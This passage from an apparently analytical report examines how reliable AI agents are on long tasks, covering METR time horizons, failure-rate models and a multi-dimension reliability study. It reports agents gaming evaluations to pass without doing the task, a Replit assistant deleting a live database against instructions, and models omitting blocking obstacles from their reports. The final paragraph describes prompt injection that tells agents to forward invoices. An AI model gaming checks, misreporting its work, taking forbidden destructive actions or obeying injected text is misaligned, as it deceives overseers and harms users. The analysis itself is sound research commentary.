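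The delay claim has held so far. Musk's forecast for 2025 failed, and the forecast of robots in 10% of American homes runs to 2030. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence invited other companies to adapt its models to their own machines, but conceded that deploying robots is challenging (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Two weeks later, Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that investors might value the company at about $20 billion.

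Brooks's dated predictions have held up too, though only the two about laboratory demonstrations have come due. Figure's results in 30 homes don't refute his prediction about robots getting around a house. He allowed for such a demonstration from 2026 onward, and he requires a robot that can deal with steps, which Figure's three chores didn't test. His explanation has held up less well, because robots without a sense of touch have already managed several things he cited as examples of how far robots had to go.

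The claim that learned systems would still need human help has also held for robots that handle varied objects. Ultra and Weave both rely on remote workers, and Brooks wrote in January 2026 that every humanoid company's plan for customers' homes involved a person operating the robot remotely. His own company's warehouse robots run without remote staff, but they move loads rather than handle individual objects, and anyone nearby can take hold of one and redirect it.

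It is too early to judge the residual-failure claim in homes, because no household robot has good average results yet. Packing robots are closer to that, so a breakdown of Ultra's interventions would test the claim better than a video of a robot making a bed.

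## How reliable are general AI agents on long or unusual tasks?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A long task gives it many chances to fail. Suppose it gets each step right with a probability of 99%, its mistakes are independent, and any one of them ruins the result. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then:

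0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

With 99.9% per step the chance rises to 90%, but a task of 1,000 steps brings it back down to 37%.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, used this argument in 2023 against language models themselves. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun argued that if every token has some fixed chance of taking the answer permanently off course, long answers will almost certainly be wrong. Robots that learn by imitation have a similar problem, because one bad movement makes another more likely.

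Small error rates do compound over long tasks, but that calculation leaves out the repair of mistakes. The computer-checked proof that Levent Alpöge wrote with Claude is 17 million lines long. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, a proof that long would come out right about once in 24 million attempts. The proof could succeed because a checking program rejects faulty steps, which the model or the mathematician can then rewrite. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes reduces an error rate of 1% per step to 0.1%, so it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time.

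Models have become better at adapting to their mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) compared failed attempts by an early GPT-4 model with those of a later one, and found that the later model much more often changed its approach instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they needed, and mistakes are hardest to notice under these conditions.

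### Do agents have a half-life?

Kwa and colleagues also introduced the time horizon, which their organisation, the non-profit METR, now uses to track progress. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the professionals' times. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent usually works several times faster than the professionals.

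In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate would then halve at regular intervals, like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. An agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. The steps don't have to be equally long or equally hard, as long as the risk is spread evenly.

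According to this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but in METR's original data it was between a sixth and a quarter. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25 minutes (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at just over one hour.

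Some of this gap may come from errors in estimating how long each task takes a person. METR (2026) expects these errors to push 80% horizons down, and to push 50% horizons up for the most capable models. Correcting for them might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. Even a 60% cut would leave Opus 4.6's 50% horizon more than five times its uncorrected 80% horizon.

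The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. If an agent succeeds about 80% of the time across that range, a small change in its results could move its 80% horizon from 5 minutes to 25.

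Ord gave up the constant-risk model in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Ord's original model is the case where k is 1; when k is lower, the risk of failure seems to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents should therefore do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than the original model predicts.

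Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes an alternative to modeling a task as a chain of steps. It treats each attempt like a chess game between the agent and the task, where the agent's chance of winning depends on the difference between their ratings. In the simplest version, the success rate is h/(h + t), where t is the task's duration and h is the duration at which the agent succeeds half the time.

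| Model, for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours | 80% success at | 99% success at | Success on 64-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes | 6% |
| Ratings | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 20% |
| Falling risk, k = 0.6 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds | 20% |

The three models' predictions differ most at the high success rates that much useful work requires. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's usual curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result. By the rule of three, an agent would need 300 successes in a row to show a success rate of at least 99% at one task length.

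### Slips, or tasks the agent can't do?

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same falling hazard curve as an agent that becomes safer as it works. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, and its risk of failure stays constant within each task. Its overall success rate falls by 28% as task length increases from zero to one hour, but by only 7% from ten hours to eleven, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier tasks.

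METR gives each agent six attempts at every task, and the results suggest that tasks differ a great deal in how likely an agent is to succeed. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin flip, about 97% of the tasks would have had mixed results. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

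The compounding argument doesn't seem to explain all of these failures. If they were random slips, a second attempt would have as good a chance as the first, but a third of GPT-5's tasks apparently contained something it couldn't do however often it tried. Critics of learned systems would expect such failures from gaps in the training data, though a task can also be too hard for an agent without being unusual.

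It also makes agents somewhat better at repeating a success. If the risk of failure were constant and errors were independent, tasks would have to be four times shorter for an agent to succeed four times in a row as often as it succeeds once on the longer tasks. In METR's data, they had to be only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, according to figures Zhao cites.

Zhao's own experiments suggest the opposite. In four of them, two open models worked through sequences of steps that a program could check. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, accuracy on the same opening steps fell every time. The main cause seemed to be the longer lists that the models had to consult. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work. But extrapolating from an agent's error rate on short tasks, as in the 100-step calculation, could overestimate its reliability on long ones,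 because a step may be harder when it is part of a longer task.

### The latest models on real work

By spring 2026 METR was running out of difficult tasks and warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new task set that includes much longer tasks. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish some that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

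The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR handles the times people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

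The models did less well on tasks where METR asked for judgment. When they had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents do the work of the company's researchers. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

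In September, in an earlier post also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be accurate, because an agent that sometimes completes a three-day task may still fail at half of the three-hour ones, and a manager deciding what to delegate needs to know that failure rate.

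*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such results with forecasts based on METR's chart. For September 2026, the forecast 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes.

Naam's comparison probably uses too long a horizon, because it extrapolates METR's horizons from a different index of AI ability. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon is a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon. If that holds for the best models and their 50% horizon is 40 hours, their 80% horizon would be about 7 to 10 hours, which is still more than 30 times OpenAI's figure. For matched models, Naam's comparison gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

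OpenAI's two figures also fit the constant-risk model badly. Under that model, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks that take about 50 minutes, but it reaches 80% only at 12 minutes. It apparently fails quite a few short tasks too.

Differences between METR's tasks and office work help explain the gap. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that scores the result, while office work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten preferences. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score the work. A company's list of tasks may also include some that nobody could complete, which would make its agents look less reliable than they are.

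*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models work that its own staff do. None of the models met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that led its general index of AI ability.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A contribution could be anything from one sentence of advice to a complete rewrite, and a company may want an engineer involved even when the agent would have managed alone. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the agents would fail without help, and the same limit applies to figures on Waymo's remote assistants.

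### What did the reliability study find?

Someone who uses an agent every day also needs to know whether it will do the same thing tomorrow and how much damage it does when it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these properties separately from ability, using an approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can be disastrous. They released the study in February and later added newer models.

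| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Five runs of every task, comparing results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small disturbances? | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, and tool faults with a probability of 20% |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Its confidence after each task, compared with the result |
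| Safety | How bad are its failures? | A language model looks for broken rules and rates their severity |

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In the other, τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the full set, agents looked more overconfident than they were because correct work was sometimes counted as wrong due to errors in the answer key.

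Overall reliability improved only a little across models released over 24 months. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. The overall score is the average of the first three dimensions, which changed in quite different ways.

Consistency stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the cost varied widely, especially on GAIA. For results, the measure is:

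consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeed. A task the agent always solves scores 1, one it solves in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one it solves in three out of five scores 0.04. A task the agent never solves also scores 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability.

As a result, progress can lower the score. If a model goes from no successes to three out of five, its score drops from 1 to 0.04, even though users would prefer the newer model. This may partly explain the flat trend, and also why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the second finding to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. A fairer test of progress would include only tasks that both the old and new models can sometimes solve.

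The robustness results are odd given the long-tail argument. Most models coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, which sound like unusual events. Yet many did worse when a request was only reworded, for instance from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The newest models were modestly better at this.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration, which means that an agent reporting 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time, has clearly improved. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong. This improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user find the 20% of tasks it failed.

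The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and most violations were not severe. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score like this:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity)

By this formula, an agent that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that makes a minor mistake in 4% of tasks, if a minor mistake counts a quarter as much. An airline would not consider the two equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because averages hide rare disasters, but their safety score is also an average. It is also based on only 130 attempts, with five runs of each of 26 tasks. A model with no severe violations in 130 attempts could still commit them in about 2% of cases, and repeated runs of the same task provide less information than runs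 of 130 different tasks.

The study used one software set-up for each task set, and another might have given different results. It also ended before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 appeared. Epoch's test and OpenAI's internal figures suggest that later models are still not dependable on open-ended work, but neither measures consistency the way the study did, so they don't show whether the slow trend has continued.

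### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the computer-vision team for Tesla's driver assistance, described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the first. Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there, and he expected useful agents to take a decade rather than a year. He argued that production software resembles driving because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

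The idea that each extra nine of reliability takes equal work is a rule of thumb that nobody has measured. It is more optimistic than the scaling laws for data, in which each tenfold cut in error takes a large multiple of all the data used so far. But Ord's half-life model produces a similar pattern, with each further nine taking an equal amount of time. If horizons double every four months and the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, an agent's 99% horizon will reach a given length about two years after its 50% horizon did, and each further nine will take another 13 months. If k is 0.6, the 99% horizon will take about three and a half years to catch up, and each further nine will take 22 months.

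By this estimate, agents that could do half of all one-hour tasks in 2025 would do 99% of them in 2027 or 2028, if the horizon grows steadily and the curve keeps its shape. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it hasn't measured them.

### How do agents differ from cars?

Unlike a car in traffic, which gets one attempt, a software agent can often run tests, restore an earlier version of its work and try again, so its first attempt may not need to be extremely reliable. If each attempt independently has an 80% chance of success and a perfect test rejects every bad result, the agent has a 99.2% chance of getting a correct result within three attempts.

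Coding agents became popular well before they were highly reliable because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, a programmer usually reviews the code before it takes effect. They recommend stricter standards for agents that act without review, since an agent that fails unpredictably at a tenth of its tasks may be a helpful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person.

Retrying does little for tasks that an agent never solves, such as the third that GPT-5 failed on all six attempts. It also makes everything depend on the test. Suppose the test accepts one wrong result in ten, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. The share of accepted results that are correct is then:

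p ÷ (p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

Suppose an agent retries a task until its result passes a test that accepts every correct result and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent is right on 80% of attempts, 97.6% of the results that pass are correct. If it is right on 20%, only 71% are correct, and if it can't do the task at all, every result that passes is wrong. Allowing more attempts doesn't change these percentages, because they depend on how often the agent is right and how many wrong results the test accepts. METR has this problem in its own evaluations, where agents sometimes get a passing score without really doing the task, so human reviewers have to check suspicious runs and correct the scores.

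Much office work can't be checked automatically. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the reliability study, so their view isn't entirely independent of it, but METR found the same pattern in its update. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded, as in coding and mathematics. It may take a year, by contrast, to find out whether a choice of research direction was right.

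Human review also depends on the agent fully reporting its work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If a report looks finished, a reviewer has no reason to search for a file that the agent never opened. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent greatly reduce these omissions. OpenAI could make this fix because it had already tested for them.

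An agent's mistakes can be undone only while it works on a copy. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A sent email or a completed payment can be just as hard to reverse. Developers can require approval for such steps, but then a person has to be available and pay attention, the same sort of help Waymo gets from its remote assistants.

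Agents also have no equivalent of Waymo's service area, which the company could extend one city at a time. A user may ask a general agent for a tax return and then a database repair. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined fields other than programming, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a horizon measured on software is weak evidence of how well an agent will handle an unfamiliar request. A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by limiting its agent to one job, such as changing airline bookings, though this makes the agent less general.

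The last difference is that other people can deliberately cause failures. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, perhaps telling it to forward the user's invoices. The agent receives this text along with the user's request and may treat it as part of the task. As with the Go programs, a good record in ordinary use can't show how an agent will do against an attacker. The reliability study didn't include such attacks. An attacker can also send the same message to thousands of people, and if they all use the same model, their agents may fail together.
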